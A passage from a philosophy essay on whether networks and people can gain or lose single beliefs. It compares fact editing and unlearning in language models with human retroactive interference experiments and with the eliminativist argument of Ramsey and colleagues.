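An edit that changed only one answer would fail as a change of belief, even though it would be perfect by the standard used so far. Someone who comes to believe that the Space Needle is in Paris should also expect to find it in France, and should stop recommending it to visitors to Seattle. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. The requirement of independent change allows such inferences, and Egan's amendment, that closely related beliefs come and go together, practically requires some of them.

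Editing one fact with ROME can also change related outputs. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie's field was medicine, it wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and, in another text, that he had invented the first vaccine. It still wrongly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The new claims about Curie look more like association than reasoning, because being a doctor doesn't imply having invented a vaccine.

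Other facts that should change with an edit don't change at all. Editing the Space Needle's location doesn't change the model's answer to "What is Seattle's most famous landmark?", and Meng and colleagues say that changing both takes two edits. This follows from the formula, because the edit acts on the key that the model forms when it reads the name "Space Needle", and a question that never mentions the name might not produce that key. Null-space methods could make this worse if the protected sample includes a fact that should change as a result of the edit. The method will then preserve that fact, just as replay can preserve an outdated belief.

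An edit often fails to carry over even to a rewording of the same fact. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 98.8% of the original CounterFact prompts after 1,000 edits, but to only 54.4% of the reworded ones. It is hard to say that a model believes something if it gives that answer only for one wording of the question.

Thede and colleagues included harder questions that require the model to combine two facts from the updates. For example, the updates might include the facts that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The model is then asked who makes the product that the podcast is named after. None of the methods did well. ROME and MEMIT had already ruined the models, so their failure here shows little about ripple effects in particular.

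A method that doesn't change the weights failed in a more telling way. It stores the new facts outside the model and adds the two most relevant ones to the prompt when a question arrives. Its accuracy was almost perfect on the new facts themselves and 79% on reworded questions, but on the combined questions it stayed close to the level before any updates. One reason was that it found both facts in only 10% of cases. But even with both in the prompt, the models did little better than with one. Some of the missing ripple effects are therefore due to weak reasoning in these models, which date from 2023 and 2024, and better editing would not produce them.

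Holmov and colleagues propose a further reason. If an edit only suppresses the old fact when someone asks about it directly, the old fact may still affect answers to related questions. This is plausible, but their experiments reversed edits and did not test how the edits affected related answers. Training on many varied documents, as Slocum and colleagues did with the cake temperature, gives a fact much more influence on related answers but changes far more of the model.

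So an edit can change facts it should have left alone, or fail to change facts that should have changed with it. The usual scores detect only the first failure, because they count the neighbouring facts that stayed the same and so reward narrow edits. A fair test would also need a list of answers that should have changed. Drawing up that list means deciding what follows from what, which runs into the same unclear line between inference and interference as Henry's case.

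### Removing a fact

Henry loses a belief during his nap and gains none in its place. The edits described so far add a false belief, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. Removing knowledge from a trained model is usually called unlearning, and the most direct method is to train the model to make the true answer less likely. Hase and colleagues tried this, calling it "fact erasure". For example, they lowered the probability of "Spain" as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

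The first difficulty in erasing a fact is deciding what the model should answer instead. If all the probability taken from "Spain" goes to "Sweden", the result is the same as a false edit. In another experiment, researchers used a better target, which reasonably imitates not knowing. They added noise to the university's name, recorded the model's answer when the noise hid the subject, and trained the model to give the same answer without the noise. Tracing where the model stored a fact was no more help in erasing it than in rewriting it, and across all the variants it explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success.

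A second difficulty is that training a model not to give an answer does not slow down as it succeeds. When a trainer raises or lowers the log-probability of an answer, the push on that answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. The push shrinks toward zero as the model learns an answer and p approaches 1, but when the trainer lowers the log-probability, p approaches 0 and the push grows toward its maximum and stays there. Unless something interrupts it, training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. By the overlap formula, every such step also makes "Spain" less likely for other Spanish universities. Stopping early or penalizing changes to other answers limits the damage.

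The third difficulty is knowing whether the fact has been removed. As with forgetting, the fact may still be stored but no longer accessible, and the masking results suggest that edits often have this effect.

Facts added by editing are easier to remove. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a method that weakens selected components of an edited weight matrix. The method reversed chosen edits and largely preserved the others, even without a list of which ones to protect. This is quite close to Henry's nap, since the model loses an added fact and returns to its earlier answer. Reversing many edits together was harder than reversing one at a time because the reversals interfered with each other. Reversal was usually easier when the original edit had changed one layer instead of several, probably because the fact was less spread out.

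That last result suggests that removal would be cleaner if training had concentrated the knowledge in one place. A trainer can try to do this by letting examples on a chosen subject change only a reserved group of weights, then switching those weights off to remove the knowledge. Success depends on keeping the subject out of the other weights and keeping everything else out of the reserved ones. Keeping the subject out of the other weights is difficult if it also comes up in unlabelled text. An outside store of the kind that Thede and colleagues tested is the extreme case. Its owner can delete one entry without changing the others, but this doesn't remove what the model learned in its original training.

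Reserved weights also remove knowledge by subject. Switching off the group that holds everything about Henry's house would remove the location of both his keys and his bed. To remove single facts, the trainer would need to reserve a separate group of weights for each one, and the network would start to resemble a look-up table and generalise less well, as French described.

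## How does human forgetting compare?

People also forget old things because they learn new ones. Psychologists call this retroactive interference, and they had studied it for most of a century before anyone reported its catastrophic form in networks. Researchers usually judge networks against Barnes and Underwood's 1959 experiment, which McCloskey and Cohen adapted for their network.

In *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall* (Delprato, 1968), volunteers learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, until they got through the list once without a mistake. Different groups then spent one, five, ten or twenty trials on a second list, which paired the same syllables with new adjectives. Afterward, all the volunteers saw the eight syllables again and had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each.

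The more trials people had on the second list, the fewer adjectives they remembered from the first. But they forgot gradually and never forgot more than about half the list, whereas the network lost nearly everything.

According to an older theory, learning the second adjective leaves the first association at full strength, and people fail to give the first adjective only because the second comes to mind more readily. If so, forgetting should rise and fall with the number of second-list answers people give by mistake. But Melton and Irwin found in 1940 that as people practised the second list more, these mistakes became common and then much rarer, while forgetting stayed high. They suggested that the first associations also weaken while people learn the second list, a process they called unlearning. Barnes and Underwood asked for both adjectives and gave people time and space for both answers,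 so competition between the two should have mattered little. Most psychologists therefore took the remaining loss as evidence of unlearning.

### Unlearned or out of reach?

Greeno, James and Dapolito (1971), in *A Cognitive Interpretation of Negative Transfer and Forgetting of Paired Associates*, doubted that the old pairs had been lost from memory. In one of their experiments, people learned a list of ten pairs of adjectives and then a second list, studying each until they got through it once without a mistake. They then took four tests in a row on the first list. The table shows how the results depended on the second list, with 18 people in each group.

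| Test of the first list | Old cues, new answers | Old cues and answers, re-paired | New cues and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write both answers to each cue | 57% | 81% | 88% |
| Complete each answer from two of its letters | 72% | 98% | 89% |
| Write the first-list answers only | 70% | 69% | 93% |
| Match cues with answers | 94% | 72% | 97% |

The 57% figure is close to Barnes and Underwood's result. A second list with different cues caused much less forgetting, so most of the forgetting came from learning new answers to old cues.

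The people who learned new answers to old cues missed 77 first-list answers on the first test, but supplied 44 of them when shown two of the letters. This is weak evidence by itself, since anyone might complete "MA" and three blanks as "manly". They also missed 26 of the 44 again on the next test, so producing the word did not mean they knew which cue it belonged to. The matching test is better evidence. Guessing is easier on it, because each pair a person is sure of leaves fewer choices for the others. But Greeno and colleagues found the improvement too large for guessing to explain, and most of the pairs had survived in some form.

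Re-pairing had the opposite effect. People in this group seemed to remember the first list well at the start, but they did worst of all at matching. Greeno and colleagues suggest that new answers suppress a person's way of retrieving the first list but leave the memory largely intact, while re-pairing breaks up the memory itself. This resembles the difference between collapse and erosion in Palit and colleagues' language model, where a common shift hid thousands of facts and a slower drift damaged them one by one. There is no reason to think the mechanisms are the same, but in both cases a single test of recall would not have distinguished the two kinds of loss.

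Delprato found that people could recover some of the lost answers by trying to recall them. After learning two lists, some people went through the first list's cues twelve times, trying to recall the answers. They were never shown the answers, so the attempts could not have taught them the pairs again. They still did better on the final test than people who had spent the same seven minutes on something else. People who had learned only one list gained nothing from the extra attempts.

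Waiting seven minutes made no difference, but a longer wait may. In 1948 Underwood asked people for the first answer that came to mind for each cue, and found that the frequencies of the old and new answers moved closer together over 24 hours. The suppressed associations may have recovered, or the newer ones may have faded faster. A test that allows only one answer can't distinguish these explanations, because it measures only the relative strength of the two associations.

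### Two answers to one cue

Interference can also leave a memory intact but make it slower to use. In the 1970s the psychologist John Anderson had people memorise sentences that each put a person in a place, such as a hippie in a park. The more sentences people had learned about a given person or place, the longer they took to recognise any one of them. The delay, known as the fan effect, was a fraction of a second. The strictest standard for an unchanged belief, which requires that someone can still use it in every way they could before, is too strict to be useful because it would count even this delay as a change. Nobody would say that Henry's belief about his sister had changed because he took a tenth of a second longer to say where she lives.

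Other results fit the common-sense picture of separate beliefs surprisingly well. Greeno and colleagues describe experiments in which DaPolito paired pictures or short words with numbers. Some cues appeared with one number and later with another, and people then had to give two numbers for every cue. In the first experiment, they remembered the first number 53% of the time and the second 34%. They remembered both 20% of the time, close to the 18% expected if remembering one had no bearing on remembering the other.

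In a further experiment, people saw the first pairing once, twice or three times before they saw the second.

| Times people saw the first pairing | Recall of the first number | Recall of the second number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 30% |
| 2 | 73% | 29% |
| 3 | 82% | 32% |

Strengthening one association therefore left the other unchanged. Greeno and colleagues collected 25 sets of similar results from several laboratories, and the departures from independence were about as large as expected by chance.

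The earlier pairing did hinder the later one. People remembered the second number for a cue much less often than they remembered the number for a cue that had only one (34% against 58% in the first experiment). But how well they remembered the earlier pairing made no difference. People with good memories tend to remember both numbers, which could hide a tendency for the two to compete. This is less of a concern in the experiment with repeated pairings, because the researchers controlled the strength of the first association.

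A person who learns a second adjective for "dax" may no longer be able to produce the first, even though they have gained no evidence against it. If losing access counts as losing a belief, people can't always change one belief without losing another either, though the problem is usually less severe than it was in the early networks.

### Plants in summer and winter

Most comparisons between people and networks set an old experiment on people beside a new simulation of a network. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave people and networks the same task in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*.

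Participants learned where six fictional plants grew on a ring, first in summer and then in winter. Every plant's winter location was the same angle from its summer location, for example 120° clockwise. On each trial, participants marked where they thought the plant grew in summer, saw the correct location, then did the same for winter. Anyone who had noticed the rule could work out the winter location from the summer one. For one plant, participants never saw the correct winter location, so they could get it right only by using the rule.

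After ten rounds, six new plants appeared without announcement. For the Same group (103 people), the rule did not change. For the Near group (101 people), the angle changed by 30°, and for the Far group (101 people), by 180°. After ten rounds with the new plants, the original plants returned. Participants now saw the correct answers only for summer, so their winter answers showed which rule they were using.

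Each person had a matching network with 12 input units, one for each plant, and 50 hidden units. The network trained on the same sequence of trials as the person, but went through the sequence 100 times because networks learn more slowly.

Holton and colleagues measured transfer by how winter accuracy changed when the new plants first appeared. They measured interference as the estimated probability that a learner used the second rule on the original plants. They left out 28 of the 202 people in the Near and Far groups, who never learned the second rule. In both people and networks, a second rule similar to the first made the new plants easier to learn and caused more interference afterwards.

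| Difference between groups | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, Same minus Far | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Transfer, Near minus Far | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Interference, Near minus Far | 0.20 | about 1 |

The human figures are the midpoints of the ranges that Holton and colleagues report. Average interference in the two human groups differed by about half the typical spread among individuals (effect size d = 0.53), and this difference appeared in both an initial sample and a replication.

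In raw terms, the effects in networks were four to five times as large as in people. The standardized effect sizes differ far more. For transfer, the d between the Near and Far groups was 62.93 for networks and 0.93 for people. The raw differences are a fairer comparison because d divides the difference by the spread within groups, and networks in the same group hardly varied.

Some of the remaining gap in transfer arises because people and networks made different kinds of errors. An answer on the opposite side of the ring scores 0, and random guesses average 0.5. Networks in the Far group applied the old rule to the new plants, so their answers were almost exactly opposite the correct ones. People in that group gave widely scattered answers, which lowers the score less.

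The networks' hidden activity explains their interference. In the Near group, a network represented both sets of plants with the same patterns of hidden activity, so training on the second rule overwrote the first. In the Far group, the patterns for the new plants ended up at right angles to those for the old plants, and the first rule survived. Holton and colleagues had no brain recordings, so they can't tell whether people do anything similar.

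### Lumpers and splitters

Averages hide a nearly even split in the Near group. Of the 80 people whose results counted, 38 mostly used the second rule when the original plants came back, and 42 mostly went back to the first. Holton and colleagues call the 38 lumpers and the 42 splitters, Darwin's terms for naturalists who preferred to merge species and those who preferred to divide them.

The researchers produced similar differences in networks by changing the size of the starting weights. Networks that start with small weights develop compact patterns of activity that reflect the rule (the "rich" regime). Networks that start with large weights mostly keep their initial varied, random patterns and learn to read answers from them (the "lazy" regime).

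| | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy when new plants appeared | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy on the plant whose winter location they never saw | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer locations | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Knew in which half of the study each plant first appeared | 76% | 90% | – | – |

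Lumpers did better than splitters wherever the rule could help, but worse at remembering individual plants. French described the same trade-off between generalisation and interference in networks. Holton and colleagues also tried networks with elastic weight consolidation, replay or separate modules. None matched the splitters as well as the lazy networks did, because splitters both avoided interference and generalised poorly.

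It is less clear that the lumpers lost any beliefs through interference. The task tests a rule, and someone who works out winter locations from a rule may never have stored them separately. If the rule changes, all six inferred answers change with it. Participants also had some reason to change the rule, because nobody told them that the new plants followed a rule of their own. They might well have concluded that the angle was now 90° for everything, and once the old plants returned, they got no winter answers to correct them. In a further analysis, lumpers looked more like people who had gradually updated a single rule than people who switched between two.

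People had to memorise the summer locations one by one, so those answers would be closer to a test of separate beliefs, but the measure of interference uses only the winter answers. The experiment also took about 35 minutes, so it provides little evidence about memories that people have had for years.

### One task at a time

In an earlier experiment from the same Oxford laboratory, people learned well on the training schedule that causes catastrophic interference in networks. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, had about 200 people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. How well a tree did depended on its leafiness in one garden and on its number of branches in the other. Participants had to learn these rules from the rewards they received.

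Some participants had 200 trials in one garden and then 200 in the other (blocked training). Others switched every 20 trials, every two trials or at random. All then took a test without feedback in which the gardens alternated unpredictably. Those who had blocked training did best. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* reports their accuracy as 91.8%, compared with 87.6% for those who had switched at random.

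Flesch and colleagues gave the same task to image-recognition networks. The networks learned both gardens almost perfectly when training switched between them at random. When they were trained on one garden and then the other, their accuracy on the first fell to chance as they learned the second.

The errors people made suggest why blocking helped. After random switching, they were more likely to apply one compromise rule in both gardens, preferring trees that were fairly leafy and fairly branchy. After blocked training, they kept the two rules apart. The benefit was largest for people who already tended to sort the trees by leafiness and branchiness before the experiment. When Flesch and colleagues first trained a network to represent trees along those two dimensions, this reduced its forgetting but did not eliminate it.

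Blocked training doesn't always help people. When each garden's rule combined leafiness and branchiness in a way that was hard to put into words, overall accuracy was about the same whether training was blocked or mixed. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* cites earlier work in which blocking helped when a simple rule separated the categories (d = 0.47) and mixing helped when no simple rule did (d = 0.33).

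The gardening results seem to conflict with the interference in Holton's Near group, but the tasks differ in two ways that probably matter. A picture of the garden showed people which rule applied on every trial, and the two rules were more like those in Holton's Far condition because leafiness and branchiness are unrelated. People seem to mix up two bodies of knowledge when the two are similar and nothing marks the change from one to the other, but not when they can tell them apart.

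### Two learning systems

An influential explanation of why people forget less catastrophically than neural networks is that the brain learns in two ways. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes, records new experiences quickly. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, holds general knowledge in shared connections and changes them only slightly with each experience. When the hippocampus later reactivates a memory, the neocortex learns a little more from it, interleaved with other memories. This is much like self-generated replay in a language model.

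The theory began with cases of amnesia. After surgeons removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain, the patient known as HM could barely form new memories of facts and events. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but seemed to keep older ones. In some patients, the period of lost memories reaches back 15 years or more.

Animal experiments indicate that memories stored outside the hippocampus grow stronger after learning. Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning something later performed at chance, while rats that lost it after a longer delay did much better. This counts against the simpler explanation that the brain stores every memory both in the hippocampus and elsewhere at once, and the hippocampal copy fades sooner. If the other copy only faded, waiting longer could not help. Recordings from rats also show that hippocampal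 cells that were active together while the animal explored a place tend to be active together again when it sleeps.

The two systems also differ in how much their memories overlap. O'Reilly and Norman explain in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory* that far fewer cells are active at once in the hippocampus than in the neocortex, so the patterns for different memories share fewer cells. French designed activation sharpening to reduce the same kind of overlap in networks.

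Later experiments suggest that the neocortex can sometimes learn quickly. Tse and colleagues trained rats for weeks to find food in an arena, where each of six flavours signalled a different hiding place. They then introduced two new flavours and hiding places in a single session, and the rats remembered both the next day. When the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days after that session, the rats still knew both the old and new places, so the neocortex must have learned the new ones within two days. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats learned nothing from a single session.

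McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, tried to reproduce this with a small network that already knew facts about eight plants and animals. The network learned about a trout, which swims like other fish, quickly and with little damage to what it already knew. It needed many more presentations to learn about a penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly, and it got worse on related animals. Part of the reason is that a fact that fits the patterns the network already knows produces only a small error, as in McRae and Hetherington's pretrained networks.

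The fact that the car keys are in the refrigerator is more like the penguin than the trout, because it doesn't fit well with what Henry already knows. On this theory, his hippocampus would record the fact, which might not reach the neocortex before he needed to drive. Networks A and B would then model only the neocortex, while the hippocampus would hold beliefs of this kind. This weakens any inference from catastrophic interference in a single network to human belief. But McClelland and colleagues designed the theory partly to explain why people don't show such interference, so the fact that it explains this is not independent support for it.

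### Rats that forgot an interval

Some animals may forget as badly as networks do. French's 1999 review describes experiments in which rats pressed a lever for food that became available after a fixed delay. A trained rat presses fastest around the time it expects the food, so the peak shows which delay it has learned. One group of rats learned a delay of 40 seconds, then 8, then 40 again. The second switch took them as long as the first, so having already learned the 40-second delay didn't help them relearn it faster. French suggests that learning the 8-second delay had erased the 40-second one.

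Other rats learned both delays together, with food coming sometimes after 8 seconds and sometimes after 40. They then trained for a long time with only the 40-second delay, until they no longer pressed early. When the delay changed to 8 seconds and later back to 40, they adjusted quickly each time, much as a simple network would.

This result has a weakness as evidence of interference. Once food starts coming after 8 seconds, it no longer comes after 40, so a rat that drops the old expectation is adjusting correctly to the change. It is surprising that the old learning left no trace, but that finding depends on comparing a switch from 40 seconds to 8 with a switch from 8 to 40, and the two may not be equally hard. Rats that had never learned the 40-second delay would have made a better comparison.

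French wonders whether less developed animals lack the division between hippocampus and neocortex that may protect people. That can't be the whole explanation for rats, which have both structures and supplied much of the evidence for the theory. But McClelland and colleagues note that damage to the hippocampus leaves some simple kinds of conditioning unaffected, and learning when to press a lever may be one of them.

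### Does anyone lose exactly one belief?

Everyday forgetting that seems to erase a single memory may only put it out of reach. Someone who forgets a dental appointment but remembers the rest of the week will usually say "of course" when the receptionist rings, which suggests that the memory was still there, like most of the pairs in Greeno's matching test. Henry's forgetting has to be more complete than this. If he would say "of course" on hearing the word "refrigerator", it is doubtful that he had completely forgotten. If no reminder would help, he has probably forgotten other things too, such as opening the refrigerator door with the keys in his hand.

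Brain disease removes knowledge more permanently, but seldom one fact at a time. In semantic dementia, which damages the front of the temporal lobes, people gradually lose their knowledge of what words and things are. McClelland notes that they lose details about particular items while keeping what is true of the whole category, and overuse common names and properties. A patient might still know that a zebra is an animal but call it a horse. Networks with distributed storage break down in a similar way when researchers damage them, because many items support what is general and only a few weights distinguish one item from similar ones. This damage differs from interference because new learning doesn't cause it. Still, it suggests that much of what people know about zebras and horses depends on shared mechanisms. Because the loss is gradual, it is also hard to say when a patient stops believing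 that zebras have stripes.

Stich described a case with the same difficulty in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. The assassination of President McKinley had deeply shocked Mrs T when she was a young woman. In old age her memory gradually failed. Near the end of her life she would still say, when asked, that McKinley had been assassinated, but she could not say whether he was dead or what an assassination was.

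Most people are reluctant to say that Mrs T still believed it. If they are right, she could still say the sentence but had lost the belief, because she had lost the other beliefs that gave the sentence its point. Her case is almost the reverse of Henry's. It also resembles that of the language models that could recite the fact about Zorvathine but not use it, although they had never learned to use it and Mrs T once could. Her case suggests that believing McKinley was assassinated is a matter of degree, and that there may be no moment when she lost that belief alone. It doesn't show that unrelated beliefs must be lost together.

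A researcher would find it very hard to show that Henry forgot where his keys were and nothing else. Suppose the researcher had asked him about 300 randomly chosen beliefs before his nap, and he gave the same answers afterwards. If Henry had 100,000 beliefs and had lost 1% of them, or 1,000, a sample of that size would still miss every loss about one time in twenty.

His answers would probably not all be the same, either. In DaPolito's first experiment, people who had just learned arbitrary pairs took the same test twice, with nothing new to learn in between. On the second test, they got wrong between 3% and 22% of the answers they had previously gotten right, depending on the kind of pair. Ordinary beliefs are surely more stable, but even a small rate of such errors would make it hard to detect the loss of a single belief. Questioning can also change the memories it is supposed to measure.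 Delprato found that unaided attempts at recall brought old answers back.

These difficulties affect the comparison with networks, though not Ramsey and colleagues' use of Henry's story. A researcher can copy a network before training it, then ask the copy and the trained network thousands of questions and count the answers that differ. Nobody has tested a person nearly as thoroughly, so it remains an assumption that people can gain or lose one belief while all their unrelated beliefs stay exactly the same.

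## Do separate beliefs need separate storage?

The experiments on forgetting suggest a simple argument that networks cannot have beliefs:

1. Beliefs are states that a person can gain or lose one at a time, while unrelated beliefs stay as they were.
2. In a network that stores its facts in shared weights, changing the weights to add or remove one fact disturbs unrelated facts.
3. So the facts in such a network's weights are not beliefs.

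Ramsey and colleagues never put the argument this way. It combines their example of Henry with experiments they did not cite. To reach the conclusion that people have no beliefs, it also needs the premise that human memory works like such a network. But anyone who uses catastrophic interference to support eliminativism will probably say something like this.

The claim about people concerns what is possible. It makes sense to say that Henry lost one belief and nothing else, whether or not anybody ever has. The claim about networks conflicts with this only if it means that no change to the weights could add or remove one fact without affecting the rest. That is false of the small networks. The two-weight network has a setting that fits both of its facts, and changing four weights in Network A adds "Fish have eggs" without altering any of the 16 trained answers. The best single edits to language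 models come close to changing one fact alone, but don't fully achieve it.

The experiments support a weaker claim, that ordinary training usually disturbs unrelated facts, which is compatible with the claim about people. If a clerk keeps accounts in pencil and smudges the neighbouring lines whenever he erases one, the lines are still separate entries, and a more careful clerk could erase one without smudging the others.

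We could repair the argument by requiring that a believer be able to gain and lose beliefs one at a time through its own ordinary learning and forgetting, without a researcher calculating the change. Henry, for example, learns where his keys are just by hearing about it. Networks that learn by plain backpropagation do badly at this, and the experiments are directly relevant to it. But this requirement applies as much to the learning rule as to storage. Two networks could have identical weights, yet one would have beliefs because it will later learn with replay, and the other would have none because it won't. That is an odd result if a belief is something a system has now.

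I doubt that people would accept the stronger requirement anyway.

Suppose a brain injury makes a woman lose some unrelated old belief whenever she learns something new. She can say where her sister lives on Monday, but no longer can on Tuesday after a neighbour tells her about a road closure. Her friends would say that she had forgotten, which implies that she used to believe it, and would not conclude that she had never believed anything. An eliminativist could reply that her friends assume she has an ordinary memory with separate records, which the injury has made fragile. That is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend on separate records rather than on interference.

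### Turning the argument round

Someone who is sure that people gain beliefs one at a time can instead conclude that these networks, which can't, are poor models of people. Ramsey and colleagues discuss critics who made this objection, with Henry's keys as their example. Other critics, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, doubted that a network could ever go from fifteen or twenty propositions to a few thousand. The objection about size now looks weak, because the language model that Zheng and colleagues trained on invented biographies could answer questions about 100,000 people almost perfectly.

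Ramsey and colleagues remind all these critics that their thesis is conditional. If the networks are the wrong models of memory, they write, "we win by default", because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. This is logically correct but trivial, since by the same reasoning it would also be true that if the networks are right, everybody has beliefs. The thesis is interesting only if the success of the models would be a reason to give up on beliefs, and critics who merely reject the models have not challenged that claim. The reply therefore works, but anyone who wants to conclude that beliefs don't exist still has to show that the models are good.

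Interference makes it hard to show that a network can resemble human memory without gaining facts one at a time. A network with worse interference fails more clearly to gain facts one at a time, but it also resembles human memory less. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost every old sum, whereas people who learn a second list of word pairs still remember a good part of the first. Replay or a better learning rule makes a network's forgetting more like people's, but also brings it closer to gaining one fact at a time.

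A network might forget exactly as much as people do, and so be a good model of memory, but still fail a strict version of the requirement. The network would then add nothing to the argument, because an eliminativist could cite the volunteers' own forgetting instead. But it would be strange to conclude from a forgotten list of adjectives that the volunteers had no beliefs.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics also object to the models themselves. The 1990 argument uses feed-forward networks, which these critics consider too weak to explain even basic abilities such as short-term memory. If they are right, the absence of beliefs from Network A would not show that every network capable of human thought lacks them.

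### Could a network have a hidden code?

Another objection is that the networks are acceptable as models, but their storage is less mixed up than it looks. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses. Someone with a complete list of what each address contained might be unable to find the sentence, but someone who understood the system could still erase it without affecting the others. Perhaps networks also store propositions separately, in a way nobody has noticed.

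Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that such a code is impossible, and they say that finding one would seriously undermine their case. But they think it is up to the critic to show that such a code is likely.

Model editing gives the critic some support. In the computer example, storage counts as discrete because someone who knew enough could erase one sentence without affecting the rest, and single edits with ROME come fairly close to this.

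Still, being able to edit a fact is not the same as having a code, which would let a researcher read the facts a network has stored as well as write new ones. In a computer, one can list the addresses that hold each sentence, because each address holds part of only one sentence at a time. The weights changed by an edit also serve other facts, and Hase and colleagues found that editing works about as well in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Holmov and colleagues' mask suggests that many edits override the old fact without erasing it.

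Such a code would not need to give each fact its own weights. Consider another network with two weights and no hidden units, and let its two facts have the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles. The right answers are 1 and −1, and an answer of 0 means that the network is undecided. Multiplying each key by its right answer gives one component for each fact, and the weights are the sum of the two components:

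weights = 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + (−1) × (0.8, −0.6) = (−0.2, 1.4)

To remove fact 1, subtract its component.

| | Weights | Answer to fact 1 | Answer to fact 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts stored | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | −1 |
| Component for fact 1 removed | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | −1 |

Both weights helped encode both facts, and both weights changed, but the network lost only fact 1. The same construction works with a thousand weights and a thousand facts, as long as all the keys are at right angles to one another.

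It is also possible to calculate what each component contributes to an answer. If k₁ and k₂ are the keys for the two facts, the answer to any question with key q is

answer = 1 × (k₁ · q) + (−1) × (k₂ · q)

When the question is about fact 2, the first term is zero, so the component for fact 1 contributes nothing, even though the two facts share every weight and all the weights are in use. Ramsey and colleagues say it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a role in a computation in Network A, but it does make sense to ask this about the network here.

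An eliminativist might object that the division into components is arbitrary, because the weights (−0.2, 1.4) also equal −0.2 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 1), and those components match neither fact. But the keys are the inputs that the network receives as questions about the two facts, so they are not arbitrary, and there is only one way to divide the weights between them.

A more serious problem is that the keys in a real network must overlap, because a layer can have only as many keys at right angles as there are numbers in each key, and a language model has learned far more facts than that. The component for one fact will therefore contribute a little to the answers about others. Hidden units add to the problem by transforming their inputs in ways that stop these contributions from simply adding up. ROME treats a single layer as though it worked like the example, and its successes suggest that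 this is a useful approximation, but nobody has shown that the facts in a whole trained model divide up in this way.

### Patterns of activity and dispositions

Other critics thought they could already say where a network's beliefs were, and some pointed to the activity of its hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", the activity levels of its four hidden units define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, so perhaps the belief is the state of being at that point.

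Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with thousands of other things, but a network has only one pattern of hidden activity at a time. This seems to be a decisive objection to treating such patterns as standing beliefs.

The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that the standing belief is instead the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Network A is always disposed to respond to "Dogs have fur" with that pattern, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues agree that dispositions last long enough, but object that they are not discrete, because the state responsible for one is "functionally inseparable" from the state responsible for another.

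Network A can acquire the disposition to call "Fish have eggs" true and keep all its trained answers, so it is wrong to call its dispositions "inseparable" if that means it can't gain or lose one without the others. But Ramsey and colleagues mainly have in mind cases like Inspector Clouseau's. He might have inferred that the butler was lying from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. He might also have drawn that conclusion some time ago and only now be reporting it. They see no way to say whether a network's disposition to respond to one proposition played a part in its response to another.

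This objection is much stronger. A disposition to say yes when asked about the hotel takes effect only when someone asks, and nobody has asked Clouseau.

Egan responds that theories with sentence-like storage have a similar problem. Their defenders also treat any standing belief without its own record as a disposition, and have not explained how such a belief plays a part in reasoning. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a standing belief can never be a disposition. It helps less with Clouseau's belief about the hotel, because those theories would give a belief like that its own record.

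Network A would be a bad model of Clouseau for another reason, unrelated to its shared weights. It keeps no trace of what it has just processed, so the same question always causes the same activity. To rely on the train one day and the hotel the next, a system needs something that differs between the two days, such as a recent conversation about trains. A language model can get that difference from earlier text in its prompt. We should therefore be careful about blaming distributed storage for everything Network A cannot do.

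### Forster and Saidel's counterexample

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel offered a network as a counterexample to the principle that representations with the same units and connections must all be active together. Egan describes the network as very simple, with distributed storage, and says that one can add or delete a single representation. Forster and Saidel concluded that connectionism and common-sense psychology are complementary theories, each with its own limitations.

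The network was supposed to have features that were distributed and also had separate causal roles. Ramsey replied in the same year that none of its features really had both properties.

The strength of the reply depends on its test for "truly distributed". If a feature with a separate causal role could not count as truly distributed, no counterexample would be possible, and distributed storage and discrete beliefs would be incompatible by definition. We would still have to find out whether any brain or language model is distributed in that strong sense. A better test would not mention causal roles. The usual test measures only how widely facts share weights, and a large enough version of the example with keys at right angles passes it, although each fact's contribution is still separate. Ramsey might say that these components are discrete parts, even though nobody could point to them in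 a diagram. The disagreement would then be mostly about words, and the open question would be whether trained networks contain such components.

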